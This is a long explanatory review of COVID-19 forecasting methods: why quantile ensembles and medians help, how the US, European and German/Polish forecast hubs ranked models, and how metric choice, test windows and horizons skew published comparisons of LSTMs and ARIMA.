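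$$L\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat y_k\Big)\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\hat y_k)$$

The loss on each quantile in the WIS is also convex, so an ensemble that averages quantiles can't have a worse WIS than the average WIS of its members. Individual members can still beat the ensemble, as both ARIMA and the damped trend do in the table. Averaging protects a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which model will be best.

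If the hospitals had reported 350, all four forecasts would have been too low. The members' average absolute error and the error of the mean would then both be 26.75, with no gain at all, because absolute errors cancel only when forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. Squared error always rewards disagreement, as a decomposition that *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) applies to forecast combinations makes clear:

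$$(\bar y-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_k(\hat y_k-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_k(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The last term is the spread of the forecasts. In the example it is 210.69, the difference between 256.25 and 45.56.

Similar models provide less of this benefit. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth in practice, since most forecasters have overlapping data and use similar methods. Adding a model can even make an ensemble less accurate. Mattei and Garreau give the example of two independent, equally good models joined by a copy of the first. On average the ensemble of three does no better than the pair, and it can do worse, because the copied model counts twice. For influenza and COVID-19, Shandross and colleagues cite research suggesting that an ensemble needs at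 least three models and gains less from each additional one.

### Why hubs take the median

A single absurd forecast can distort the mean. For week 12, the four methods predict 300, 397, 375 and 460, with a mean of 383 and a median of 386. If the boosting team mistypes its 460 as 4,600, the mean rises to 1,418 but the median remains 386.

In February 2021, Ohio added a large batch of deaths to its count all at once, causing a huge spike in the data available on Monday 15 February. A week later, the data provider had spread those deaths over earlier dates, but some models had already treated the spike as real. Ray and colleagues show two forecasts for Ohio from 15 February that differ by orders of magnitude. They found that the mean and the median of the models' forecasts scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had switched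 from the mean to the median at each quantile level in late July 2020. Until then, its staff had also inspected forecasts of cumulative deaths by eye.

The median resists wild forecasts only while they are a minority, and a spike in the official data can distort many models' forecasts at once. Unlike the mean, the median can also have a larger error than its member models have on average. If two models forecast 400, a third forecasts 300, and the correct number is 300, the median misses by 100, while the models miss by an average of 67.

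A hub can also give better models more weight. Ray and colleagues computed each model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and set its weight proportional to $\exp(-\theta\times\text{relative WIS})$. With $\theta=0$, all models count equally. With $\theta=5$ and only two models, one at 0.8 gets 73% of the weight and one at 1.0 gets 27%. Each week they chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best in the recent past. From November 2021, the hub forecast deaths with a weighted median of the ten models that had recently performed best.

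Weighting models by their past accuracy works if the models that did well keep doing well. According to Wang and colleagues, simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes that should in theory be superior, a finding that forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. The Delta wave shows how this can happen. In July 2021, only one model in the hub predicted the rapid rise in US cases, and it had by far the best score at the time. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst score. Ray and colleagues' weighted ensemble was giving it more weight just as its forecasts went wrong.

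## Which methods did best when forecasts were submitted in real time?

Multi-model ensembles have the strongest record in forecasting COVID-19 in real time. Among single models, almost every kind of method has beaten the last-value baseline in some cases and lost to it in others. One deep network forecast US deaths well over a year and a half, but two compartmental models did better and a simple regression on past counts came close. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2020 to 2022, when dozens of teams took part.

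### Deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models that forecast weekly US deaths between late April 2020 and late October 2021, which included the first winter surge and the Delta wave. Two of the models were the hub's own baseline and ensemble. Of the other 26 models, 17 had a lower WIS than the baseline, eight had a higher WIS, and one, a random walk, tied with it.

The table shows 12 of the 28. Both error columns are relative to the baseline, and the second uses only each model's point forecast.

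| Model | Method | Relative WIS | Relative absolute error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Mean, later median, of the submitted forecasts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Compartmental | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep network | 0.75 | 0.82 | 84% |
| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | Machine learning, type unclear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 80% |
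| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Simulation of travel and infection | 0.77 | 0.78 | 71% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Regression on past counts | 0.78 | 0.80 | 77% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | Simulation corrected by a deep network | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical growth model | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Hub baseline | Last value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Ridge regression | 1.18 | 1.08 | 63% |
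| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% |

GT-DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best evidence in this record that a deep network can work in real time. It tied for fifth among the 26 models from outside teams. It was also one of only four models that beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the four phases of the epidemic. The others were the hub ensemble, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm.

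Its relative WIS was still 19% higher than UMass-MechBayes's and only 4% lower than CMU-TimeSeries's. Because forecast errors are correlated across states and weeks, the 4% gap may be due to chance.

MOBS-GLEAM_COVID simulates how people carry infections between places, and DeepGLEAM trains a neural network to correct the output of that kind of simulation. Both had a relative absolute error of 0.78. The simulation's 50% intervals were too narrow, containing 37% of outcomes, while DeepGLEAM's were too wide, containing 70%. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals came closer to their target coverage, but its overall WIS was worse. The two entries covered different numbers of weeks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the network made the point forecasts more accurate.

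This comparison includes no boosted trees, because MIT-LCP, an entry based on gradient boosting, is not among the 28 models that qualified. Compartmental models appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, so knowing that a model was compartmental would have helped little in guessing its score.

The hub ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. But it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Combining forecasts does not guarantee accuracy, since an entry called epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the worst score, 3.17.

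The hub ensemble also tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. In its worst week for four-week forecasts, in early December 2020, 15 of the 26 other models did better.

Errors grew with the horizon, by about 76% between one and four weeks ahead for teams that covered all 50 states. For the two teams that also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The baseline's accuracy fell faster than most models' did. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, and the number of models with a lower average rose from 11 to 19. The lowest average was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below at four. A method that beats the baseline at four weeks may therefore still be less accurate at one week than repeating last week's number.

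### Cases in the United States

Cases were much harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that teams submitted between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the last-value baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it nationally.

Six models beat it at both levels, and they had little in common. Besides the hub ensemble, they were:

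- LNQ-ens1, a combination of boosted trees and a neural network
- Microsoft-DeepSTIA, a deep network that models the spread of infections over space and time
- USC-SI_kJalpha, an epidemic model that its team fits by linear regression
- LANL-GrowthRate, a statistical growth model
- CU-select, a compartmental model with assumptions about future public health measures

LNQ-ens1 did especially well. Only it and the hub ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory, and LNQ-ens1 was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level. Its success is hard to credit to one method. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a combination of two models fitted with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, and one neural network. Each week the team weighted the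 three by hand, based on their performance the week before, so human judgement may also have contributed.

LNQ-ens1's scores also benefit from when it submitted forecasts. Ray and colleagues report that it stopped contributing in June 2021, before the Delta wave and the arrival of Omicron. It therefore missed some of the hardest months to forecast, which relative WIS partly adjusts for but plain coverage does not. For most models, coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave.

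CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the eventual counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval for most locations at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues conclude that even the most accurate case forecasts were unreliable in key phases of the pandemic. The ranking of methods is therefore better evidence of which had smaller errors than of which could predict a surge.

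Another deep network, UpstateSU-GRU, forecast cases by county. It uses gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read one sequence and produce another. According to *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases*, the hub's ensemble has included its case forecasts since 4 January 2021. Inclusion is weak evidence of accuracy, because the ensemble accepted all forecasts that met its format requirements.

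### Why results by type of model are hard to interpret

Chharia and colleagues grouped 51 models of US COVID-19 cases by type and averaged their errors, using the mean absolute percentage error of forecasts four weeks ahead. Two reference forecasts, one repeating the last value and the other extending a straight line through recent counts, had errors of 48% and 54% over the whole period. About two thirds of the models failed to beat the last value, and one third failed to beat the straight line.

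The next table counts the models that beat both references in each wave.

| Wave | Last-value error | Compartmental | Machine learning | Hybrid | Ensemble | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2020–mid-February 2021 | 37% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mid-February–July 2021 | 74% | 12 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2021–January 2022 | 47% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

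These are counts, not success rates, and there were many more compartmental models than machine-learning models. Over the full period, ensembles had significantly lower errors than the other types of model, but not significantly lower than the two references. In the first wave, no ensemble beat a forecast that repeated the last observed value.

The averages can also cover different weeks for different models, because a model needed forecasts for only a quarter of the dates in a period to qualify, and nothing adjusted its score for the weeks it missed. The apparent winner, IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, had an error of 5%, but it stopped submitting forecasts after the second wave and its forecasts covered no turning point, as Chharia and colleagues acknowledge. Hybrid models had an average error of 1,421% in the third wave, but four of them beat both references, so a very small number of disastrous forecasts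 must have produced that average.

The biggest obstacle to judging deep networks is that the models' labels don't always show which ones are deep networks. Chharia and colleagues list four models in their table of machine-learning entries, and only UpstateSU-GRU is clearly a deep network. They give the inputs for OneQuietNight-ML (case reports and data on people's movements) but no algorithm. They also give inputs but no algorithm for JHU_CSSE-DECOM, which tied with GT-DeepCOVID on deaths. JHU_CSSE-DECOM could be a neural network, a tree ensemble or a regression, so its good score isn't evidence for any one of these methods.

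Deep networks also appear in other categories. Microsoft-DeepSTIA is in the compartmental table. The ensemble table includes UVA-Ensemble, which combines an LSTM with an autoregressive model and a compartmental model, and MIT-Cassandra, which contains an LSTM too. It also includes the hub's last-value baseline. An average for "machine learning" based on these categories can't show whether deep networks did better than simpler methods.

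### Europe

The European hub had a similar difficulty. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) say they asked teams for short descriptions of their methods but had little insight into the details. They also did not record whether teams changed their models over time.

Sherratt and colleagues' results are clearer on ensembles. They compared 29 models with the hub's ensemble, using forecasts for 32 countries over 52 weeks, from March 2021 to March 2022, and scored each combination of model, country, target and horizon separately. The single models' median relative WIS was 1.04, so a typical entry did slightly worse than a forecast that repeats the last observed value. The ensemble's median was 0.71, and it beat 83% of the single models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

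The ensemble's advantage lasted longer for deaths than for cases. As the forecast horizon grew from one to four weeks, its median relative WIS rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths and from 0.62 to 0.90 for cases. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that a case forecast more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay stable, because one infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. Deaths follow infections after a longer and more variable delay, which smooths out sudden changes.

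### Exponential smoothing in Germany and Poland

Two studies of Germany and Poland test classical methods more fairly. The organisers published their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the first forecasts, so they could not choose the targets or the main scores after seeing which models did best. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covered ten weeks from October to December 2020 with 13 teams. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covered 12 weekly rounds of forecasts from 15 models, starting in January 2021.

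No team entered a model that the organisers classed as a neural network. The entries were mainly compartmental models, agent-based simulations that track individual people, and models that extrapolate growth rates. The studies therefore cannot rank deep networks. But the organisers also ran three reference methods every week:

- the last value
- a trend rule, which continued the latest weekly growth rate if the last three counts had all risen or all fallen, and otherwise predicted no change
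- exponential smoothing

Dividing the published scores for two-week forecasts by the score of the last value gives these ratios:

| Period and target | Exponential smoothing | Trend rule | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020, German cases | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Late 2020, Polish cases | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Late 2020, German deaths | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Late 2020, Polish deaths | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.55 |
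| Early 2021, German cases | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Early 2021, Polish cases | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Early 2021, German deaths | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Early 2021, Polish deaths | 1.32 | 1.03 | 0.50 |

Exponential smoothing did worse than repeating the last value in six of the eight rows, and worse than the cruder trend rule in seven. Classical time-series models are therefore not always a safe choice, and a paper in which a deep network beats exponential smoothing has not necessarily shown that the network beats a forecast of no change.

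Each ratio is based on only nine or 12 forecasts for one country, so a few weeks can strongly affect it. In late 2020, German cases were level for about half of the study period, as the last-value baseline predicts. German deaths rose fairly steadily in the same months, and the trend rule had less than half the baseline's error in forecasting them.

The median ensemble beat the last value in all eight rows, though only barely for German cases in late 2020. When the organisers pooled both periods, it did worse than the last value on cases three and four weeks ahead. It was also not always the best entry at two weeks. In late 2020, an average of predictions that people entered in a web app had a WIS 11% lower than the ensemble's for German cases. These people, both experts and non-experts, could take new restrictions into account before the effects appeared in the data, whereas many of the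 models could respond only after the trend in the data changed.

Something similar happened in Poland in spring 2021. MOCOS-agent1, an agent-based model from a Polish team, had a WIS 30% below the ensemble's for cases two weeks ahead. It and another Polish simulation correctly predicted that cases would peak around the start of April, while most models predicted that they would keep rising. Both teams later explained that they had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March, so their success depended on knowledge of Polish policy as well as the type of model.

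In the first study, Bracher and colleagues found no clear sign that any type of model performed better than the others. They had only ten weeks of data, so they could have missed small or moderate differences.

### Does it help to favour the models that did well before?

If some methods were reliably better, a hub should gain by giving them more weight. Ray and colleagues tested this on the US hub's forecasts. Through April 2021, while they were still trying out designs, weighted ensembles outperformed unweighted ones for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the designs and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved death forecasts but made case forecasts worse.

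For deaths, the weighted ensemble could include models that kept performing well, notably Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, and it beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. Cases rise before deaths do, and Ray and colleagues think the best models used this to predict when the trend in deaths would change direction. Case forecasters had no equally good early signal, and the models with the best recent scores were often just extending the current trend.

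For cases, the weighted ensemble relied on LNQ-ens1 until that team stopped submitting forecasts, and then on Karlen-pypm. Karlen-pypm was one of the most dependable models for deaths but was erratic for cases, predicting the rise of the Delta wave and then missing its decline. Similarly, in January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky predicted the start of the Omicron wave but overestimated cases near the peak.

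After seeing these failures, Ray and colleagues found that capping each model's weight at about 20% or 30% would have improved the case forecasts considerably. The hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022.

Weighting did not help in Europe for either target. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble restricted to the ten best had few members in many places. Sherratt and colleagues instead weighted all the available models and also found no consistent gain. For cases four weeks ahead, their unweighted median averaged a score of 0.78 relative to the baseline, compared with 0.86 for the weighted median.

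### More recent seasons

Influenza forecasting has a longer record. CDC has run the FluSight forecasting challenge since the 2013/14 season, and many of its participants also forecast COVID-19. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed ten seasons by type of model. In the six seasons before the pandemic, when the target was the share of medical visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models. In the four seasons from 2021/22 to 2024/25, when the target was hospital admissions, the review found no consistent difference.

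Because the target changed, it's hard to tell whether machine learning caught up or statistical models lost an advantage they had on the old target. "Machine learning" is again a broad category, so the result doesn't show how deep networks in particular performed.

In the review, CDC's combined influenza forecast ranked among the top performers every year, consistent with the COVID-19 record on ensembles. At first, beating a simple baseline was no easier for influenza than for COVID-19. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models did so in 2021–22, and 12 did the following season.

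Two fairly simple models from the University of Massachusetts Amherst were among the strong single models in the COVID-19 hub's 2024/25 season. UMASS-ar6_pooled is an autoregression with parameters shared across states, and UMASS-gbqr uses gradient boosting to predict quantiles. Both learn from many series at once, an advantage that papers on deep networks often give only to the network. Google submitted forecasts in real time in 2025/26.

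### Differences between teams

Hub scores depend on a team's data and effort as well as its method, but extra data alone did not ensure a good score. Of the seven single models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less for US deaths, four used information beyond reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and three did not.

A team's experience seems to matter too. Hines and colleagues found that influenza teams with more years in the challenge tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from practice, or the less accurate ones may give up sooner. Either way, a comparison of a new team's neural network with an experienced team's regression partly reflects differences between the teams.

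A model can also change while keeping its name. On 1 March 2021, the team behind Karlen-pypm extended its model of German cases to include Alpha as a second variant, but kept the same general method. Bracher and colleagues' second study shows that the model's forecasts then went from the most optimistic of all the entries to the most pessimistic.

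## Why do published comparisons of LSTMs and ARIMA disagree?

No type of single model was reliably best in the forecast hubs. Papers that compare methods on past data usually find a winner, but the winner differs between papers, mainly because each paper runs a different and rather small test. A typical paper takes one country's daily counts, holds back the last ten to thirty days, fits a handful of models to the rest, and ranks them by average error. The ranking depends on what the models had to predict, the dates, the horizon, the error measure and, for a neural network, the random numbers that start its training.

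*Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* (Barman, 2020) found LSTMs and ARIMA about equally accurate in four countries. In *Short-Term Forecasting COVID-19 Cases In Turkey Using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (Helli, Demirci and colleagues, 2020), an LSTM beat ARIMA and Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, but lost to exponential smoothing with a damped trend. *Comparison of Traditional and Hybrid Time Series Models for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases* (Prajapati, Swaraj and colleagues, 2021) found that ARIMA beat the LSTM every time in India. An LSTM did best in *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data* (2023). In *Statistical, machine learning, and deep learning models for COVID-19 forecasting in Kenya* (Kiarie, Mwalili and colleagues, 2025), a random forest did best, followed by neural networks, with ARIMA far behind.

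| Study | Target | Test | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Running total of cases | 10 test sequences per country, May 2020 | Five days ahead in Italy: LSTMs 0.20–1.1%, ARIMA 0.29% |
| Helli and colleagues | Running total of cases | One 15-day forecast, April–May 2020 | Damped trend 0.47%, LSTM 1.69%, ARIMA 3.24%, Prophet 6.88% |
| Prajapati and colleagues | Running total of cases | Three 10-day windows, May–August 2020 | ARIMA 0.2–0.7%, LSTM 2.2–8.5% |
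| *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data* | Daily cases | Next-day forecasts in five periods, October–December 2020 | LSTM 8.8%, decision tree 10.5%, last value 14.0% |
| Kiarie and colleagues | "Total cases" and three other series | One 80:20 split, April 2020–August 2021 | Random forest 0.27%, LSTM 2.5%, ARIMA 82% |

Four of the five papers used data from 2020 only, when forecasters had weeks or months of history. Helli and colleagues trained an LSTM with more than 4,000 weights on about 30 daily totals. Such papers are now useful mainly as a record of how people tested these methods. But researchers continued to use this design after 2020, as the Kenyan paper shows. *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, another recent paper, also ranks an LSTM above ARIMA.

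The percentages in different rows are not comparable. A forecast of Ontario's daily cases with an 8.8% error may well be better than a forecast of Turkey's running total with a 1.69% error.

### Running totals make errors look small

A model can miss half of the new cases and still be almost right about the running total. If the total is 1,000,000 and the model predicts 10,000 new cases when 20,000 occur, its error on the new total is just under 1%. The same mistake earlier in the epidemic, when the total was 100,000, would be an error of 8.3%. Percentage errors on a running total therefore tend to shrink as an epidemic goes on, whether or not the forecasts improve.

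Between early May and late July 2020, the percentage error of Prajapati and colleagues' ARIMA forecasts for India fell from 0.72% to 0.25%, while the average error grew from 460 cases to 3,151.

Prajapati and colleagues also tested ARIMA on three targets for the same ten days in May:

| Target | Average miss | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of cases | 460 | 0.72% |
| Daily new cases | 285 | 7.8% |
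| Daily deaths | 44 | 44% |

The first row alone makes the epidemic look almost perfectly predictable. The 44% for deaths partly reflects low counts, since India was reporting only about 100 deaths a day.

Many papers also report $R^2$, the coefficient of determination, which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the average of the test data:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

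An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect forecast. But the average is a terrible forecast of a running total, which spends half of the period below it and half above, so almost anything beats it. Take a total that rises by $d$ cases a day for $n$ days, and a forecaster who every day repeats yesterday's total. This person is predicting that nobody will catch the disease today, and is wrong by $d$ every time. The squared errors add up to $nd^2$, the denominator is $d^2n(n^2-1)/12$, and so

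$$R^2=1-\frac{12}{n^2-1}$$

If cumulative cases rise by the same number each day, a forecast that simply repeats the previous day's total has an $R^2$ of 0.987 over 30 days and 0.999 over 100 days. An $R^2$ of 0.99 on cumulative cases is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast.

Even on daily cases, a model with a high $R^2$ can forecast badly. Alzahrani and colleagues fitted an ARIMA model to Saudi data up to 20 April 2020, and a scoping review, *Application of machine learning in the prediction of COVID-19 daily new cases*, lists it with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a percentage error of 2.16. The model predicted 7,668 new cases a day by 21 May, but *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (Chandra, Jain and Chauhan, 2021) points out that Saudi Arabia reported 2,532. The forecast assumed that the government would not impose stringent controls, so policy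 may explain part of the gap. The scoping review also gives the "best performance" among ARIMA studies to one with a percentage error of 999.1, which suggests that collecting scores from different papers is not a good way to rank methods.

### Running totals also put some networks at a disadvantage

When a running total is growing, every future value is higher than every past one. ARIMA handles this because it predicts changes, but a standard LSTM trained directly on the totals can forecast too low because its tanh function limits how high its forecasts can go.

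Helli and colleagues replaced the LSTM's tanh function with the exponential linear unit, which has no upper limit, and the error on the 15-day forecast fell from 3.33% to 1.69%. With tanh, the usual choice, the paper would have reported that ARIMA slightly outperformed the LSTM, since ARIMA's error was 3.24%. They picked the new function after comparing errors on the same 15 days, so 1.69% is probably a little lower than the error to expect on new data.

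They also gave the LSTM the number of deaths as a second input. This reduced the error to 0.99% with the new function but raised it to 3.71% with tanh. So whether the data on deaths helped depended on the activation function, which few readers would think to check.

The limit may also have hurt the LSTM in India, where its percentage error on the running total was 11 to 34 times ARIMA's. Prajapati and colleagues tested the LSTM only on running totals, so we don't know how it would have done on daily cases. Their tests on daily cases included ARIMA and a hybrid, in which a small neural network predicts ARIMA's remaining errors. The hybrid beat plain ARIMA in every test, so a network was useful there as a correction to ARIMA.

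### An error of 82% in Kenya

Kiarie and colleagues had 499 days of data and predicted each day's count from the previous 30 days. ARIMA's predictions of "total cases" were off by an average of 10,917, in a series whose highest value was 21,393. The three neural networks were off by averages of 177 to 290.

The paper's ARIMA(4,1,0) model starts from the latest count and adds a weighted sum of the last four daily changes. If it had received each day's count before forecasting the next, as the networks did, its average error could hardly have been 10,000 cases. The most likely explanation is that it forecast the whole test period, about 100 days, without receiving any new counts, although the paper describes its predictions as one step ahead and doesn't mention treating ARIMA differently. If so, the comparison is between network forecasts made one day ahead and ARIMA forecasts made up to three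 months ahead, and is almost no evidence of which method is better.

The random forest's $R^2$ of 0.9995 is also strange because a random forest can't predict a value above the largest in its training data. If "total cases" were a running total and the data were split by date, its forecasts would have been too low as soon as new cases appeared in the test period. So either "total cases" was not a running total, which would fit the paper's remark that the series fluctuates, or the split did not follow the calendar. The smallest value is 146.05 cases, so someone had also processed the counts before they were used in the models.

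Kiarie and colleagues report that the forest won on all four datasets, but these contain at most two distinct series. In every summary statistic they print, severe cases are 0.476 times total cases and deaths are 0.4 times critical cases, so each pair is the same series at two scales. Running significance tests on all four therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### The test window picks a favourite

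For week 12 of the invented admissions series, the forecasts ranged from 300 (last value) to 460 (gradient boosting), with the damped trend at 375 and ARIMA at 397. Boosting would be the most accurate if admissions reached 450, the damped trend if they leveled off at 380, and the last-value baseline if they fell to 200, even though it did not predict a fall. A researcher with one test window learns only which assumption suited those weeks.

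Turkey's first wave was already receding by late April 2020, which suits a forecasting method with a damped trend. The same method would probably have predicted too few cases if used a month earlier, though its 0.47% error was not necessarily a fluke.

Prajapati and colleagues compared the models over three windows, and their results show how quickly a ranking can change. In May, Prophet had an error of 4.3% and the LSTM 7.9%. Prophet's lead was larger in late July, at 1.9% against 8.5%. In the first ten days of August, the LSTM had the lower error, 2.2% against 3.1%, with only 11 more days of training data than in July. ARIMA beat both in all three windows, so its lead is better supported than the order of the other two.

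In *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data*, the LSTM's error ranged from 5.8% to 12.6% across five consecutive test periods. That 6.8-point spread is wider than the 5.3-point gap between the LSTM's average error and that of a baseline that repeats yesterday's count. A paper that tested on only one of these periods could have found the LSTM anywhere from excellent to barely better than the baseline.

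*Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure how much each of a researcher's choices affects accuracy. It compared forecasts of daily cases and deaths in five US states from a seasonal ARIMA model, a compartmental model and a transformer. Changing the model improved an accuracy score by 19% to 28% on average, depending on the task. Changing the length of the training data improved it by 15% to 22%, and tuning the model's settings by 10% to 16%. The paper concludes that the choice of model mattered most, though the differences were not large. A researcher who gives two models different amounts of history could therefore easily mistake the effect of the data for that of the model. All the tests ended on 15 May 2021, so the study could not measure the effect of choosing a different test period.

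### The horizon reorders the models

Helli and colleagues publish the error for each day of their forecast, which few papers do. These are the percentage errors on some of the days:

| Method | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 15 | Mean of 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 4.67 | 1.69 |
| ARIMA(6,1,0) | 0.52 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 6.06 | 3.24 |
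| Prophet | 4.34 | 0.23 | 3.71 | 15.86 | 6.88 |

Prophet was the worst method overall but the best on day 4. Its error shrank for four days and then grew steadily, as happens when a forecast starts on one side of the true curve and crosses it. The error is small on the day of the crossing even if the forecast is poor on other days. The LSTM and ARIMA had almost the same error on day 1, and most of the difference between their average errors comes from later days.

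A larger comparison, *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases* (2020), found similar reversals. It tested ten single models and ten combinations on daily cases in the United States, India, Brazil, Russia and Peru, holding back either the last 15 or the last 30 days. Its neural networks were shallow because deep ones were expected to overfit series of about 200 days. For the United States, ARIMA had the lowest RMSE of the ten single models over 15 days, and ARFIMA, a variant that allows fractional differencing, ranked seventh. Over 30 days, ARFIMA ranked first and ARIMA seventh. A small neural network that uses past values as inputs fell from third to last.

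The dates may explain part of this, because a 30-day test starts two weeks earlier than a 15-day one. Six of the single models came first in at least one of the ten tests. One of the neural networks came first in both tests for India, and no other model won twice in the same country. A paper about India alone could have recommended that network, while a paper about the United States would have recommended a classical model.

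### Error measures and scales

The Peruvian results over 30 days show that which model ranks higher can depend on the error measure. ARFIMA had a lower RMSE than the neural network (2,052 versus 2,184) and a lower mean absolute error (1,514 versus 1,818), but the network had a lower MAPE (30.6% versus 35.4%).

MAPE favors forecasts that are too low. A forecast that is never negative can't be more than 100% too low, but it can be any percentage too high. Suppose tomorrow's count is equally likely to be 50 or 200. Forecasting 50 gives an expected percentage error of 37.5%, while forecasting the midpoint, 125, gives 93.75%, even though both forecasts have the same expected absolute error, 75. A researcher who ranks models by MAPE will therefore tend to prefer those that predict too few cases, although a hospital has little reason to prefer low forecasts.

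The network in Peru probably benefited from this. *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases* also reports a symmetric version of MAPE, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Compared with ordinary MAPE, this gives a larger error when the forecast is too low and a smaller one when it is too high. The network's error rose slightly, to 32.1%, and ARFIMA's fell to 23.3%, so the network's forecasts were mostly too low and ARFIMA's mostly too high.

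In Barman's comparison for Spain, the ranking of LSTM and ARIMA depended on the error measure. For forecasts up to five days ahead, the best LSTM with three days of input had a MAPE of 0.53%, against 0.68% for ARIMA. Barman's other measure uses the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, and takes the median instead of the mean. On this measure ARIMA had the lower error, at 0.39% against 0.42%. A median over ten test sequences is hardly affected by one or two bad misses, so a model that is usually close scores well even if it sometimes fails badly.

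Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale can alone change how models rank. If one model predicts 30 cases when 20 occur, and another predicts 2,100 when 2,000 occur, the first has the smaller error in cases (10 against 100) but the larger error on the logarithmic scale (0.41 against 0.05). Raw errors mostly reflect the peak of a wave, while logarithmic errors give the quiet weeks before it as much weight. Both measures are defensible, but a model that predicts the start of a wave and overshoots the peak will look much better on the logarithmic one.

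The scale of the inputs also matters, because some machine-learning methods, such as support vector regression, are sensitive to it. Kiarie and colleagues used support vector regression with the same settings on all four Kenyan series, and described rescaling the data for the networks but not for this method. Its MAPE was 26.5% on total cases and 17.5% on severe cases, even though the severe series is just the total series multiplied by 0.476. On deaths, which are about a fifteenth as numerous as total cases, its MAPE was 2.6%. The method was much less accurate than the LSTM on total cases but more accurate on deaths, and it's hard to see any epidemiological reason for that.

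### Random starts and many versions

The Kenyan data can show how much a network's random starting weights matter, because they happen to include pairs of series in which one is a multiple of the other. The researchers rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 before giving it to the networks, so the two series in a pair became practically identical inputs. Any large difference in percentage error between them should therefore come from chance in the training.

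The LSTM's error was 2.5% on total cases, 3.9% on severe cases, 6.6% on critical cases and 4.0% on deaths. A gated recurrent unit network had a lower error than a plain recurrent network on critical cases (1.9% versus 2.9%) but a higher error on deaths (2.6% versus 2.1%), a reversal that seems due to chance alone.

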